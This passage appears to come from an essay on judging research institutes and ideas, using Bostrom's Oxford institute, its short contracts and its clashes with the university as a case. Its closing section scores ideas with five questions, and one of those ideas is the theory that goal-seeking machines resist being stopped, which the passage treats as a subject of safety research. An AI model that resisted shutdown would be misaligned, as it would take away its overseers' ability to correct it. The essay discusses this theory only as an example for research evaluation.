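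The institute hired people on contracts of two or three years, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and extended perhaps 30 percent of those contracts. This was close to hits-based giving applied to people. Bostrom could take a chance on someone unusual because a bad hire's contract would simply expire. But the staff bore the risk, and the institute wanted long-term security for itself that it didn't give them. Sandberg thinks short contracts selected people who loved the work, though they may also have selected people who could afford to be out of a job.

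Sandberg valued a mix of disciplines and regretted that Oxford's rules made it hard to achieve. The institute could rarely hire senior people from outside philosophy. Requiring conventional academic careers also excluded some candidates from under-represented groups, so he advises others to avoid such requirements.

Relations with the university went badly partly because the two sides valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The staff invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into their account. Sandberg admits that they put too little work into university politics, misjudged how their messages would sound to outsiders,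 and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it.

Bostrom also kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard, which he usually updated at night. He told Ough that its workings were "shrouded in mystery". The score was presumably partly a joke, but the institute had no other measure that the faculty could check, and the faculty's own measure missed most of what the institute cared about. A short annual list of predictions and results might have let them argue about the research instead of SIM cards and travel forms.

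The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also concluded from Project Hindsight that every field needs several sources of funding. It found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people their peers did not regard as the leading experts. In a sample of these cases, the successful researchers had disagreed with their colleagues about which approach was promising, then moved elsewhere and found new money. The governance researchers who left Bostrom's institute in 2021 did something similar, and their centre continued after the institute closed.

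One of Sandberg's colleagues doubted that anybody could copy the institute from a description. The colleague thought it depended on a few rare people and the culture they created, and that an administrator who reproduced only its structure would be practising a "cargo cult". This is plausible, but it limits what a funder can learn from the institute, because nobody can separate the effect of the short contracts from the effect of Bostrom's presence.

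### Questions to ask early

An evaluator can also ask questions about an idea itself, without waiting to see whether it leads to a law or a grant. The table applies five such questions to two ideas whose later history is known. The first is the theory that goal-seeking machines will have reasons to resist being stopped, as it stood at the start of 2014. Two years later, a DeepMind scientist was doing research on it. The second is the windfall clause, as it stood at the end of 2020. No company is known to have adopted it.

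| Question | Machines that resist being stopped | The windfall clause |
|---|---|---|
| Would anyone act differently if they accepted it? | Yes, AI developers | Yes, AI companies |
| Can people use it without accepting the whole theory? | Yes, by studying a simple robot | Yes, by drafting an ordinary contract |
| Could anyone find out that it is wrong? | Partly, through mathematics and experiments | Partly, by asking companies to sign |
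| Have outsiders taken it up? | Hardly any | Hardly any |
| What will it cost those who adopt it? | Little at first | More as their profits grow |

The first four answers are almost the same for both ideas. The first three would have led an evaluator to support both, but an evaluator who relied on outside interest would have rejected both. Only the question about cost separates them. Studying stop buttons needed only a researcher's time, whereas the windfall clause asked companies to promise to give up profits their investors hoped for.

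These questions were also written with the unfair advantage of knowing how both ideas turned out. A proper test would apply them to twenty ideas from 2026, record the answers and review them in 2046.

Even if such a test showed that asking how much adopters must give up helps predict which ideas get used, it wouldn't show which ideas are valuable. Officials in Washington readily adopted the word "superintelligence" because it committed them to very little. The windfall clause might do far more good than many ideas that are easier to adopt, if a company ever signed it and kept its word. A funder who likes an idea that requires a large commitment might expect that publishing a paper won't be enough. She might also pay for lawyers and negotiators, and have them ready for when companies need something from a government.

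None of the five questions is about harm, so an evaluator also needs to ask who might misuse the idea and whether they would have thought of it anyway. She could have asked this about superintelligence at the start of 2014. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a dangerous race between AI teams the previous October, and it would have been reasonable to wonder whether a bestseller about superintelligence might persuade someone to join such a race.
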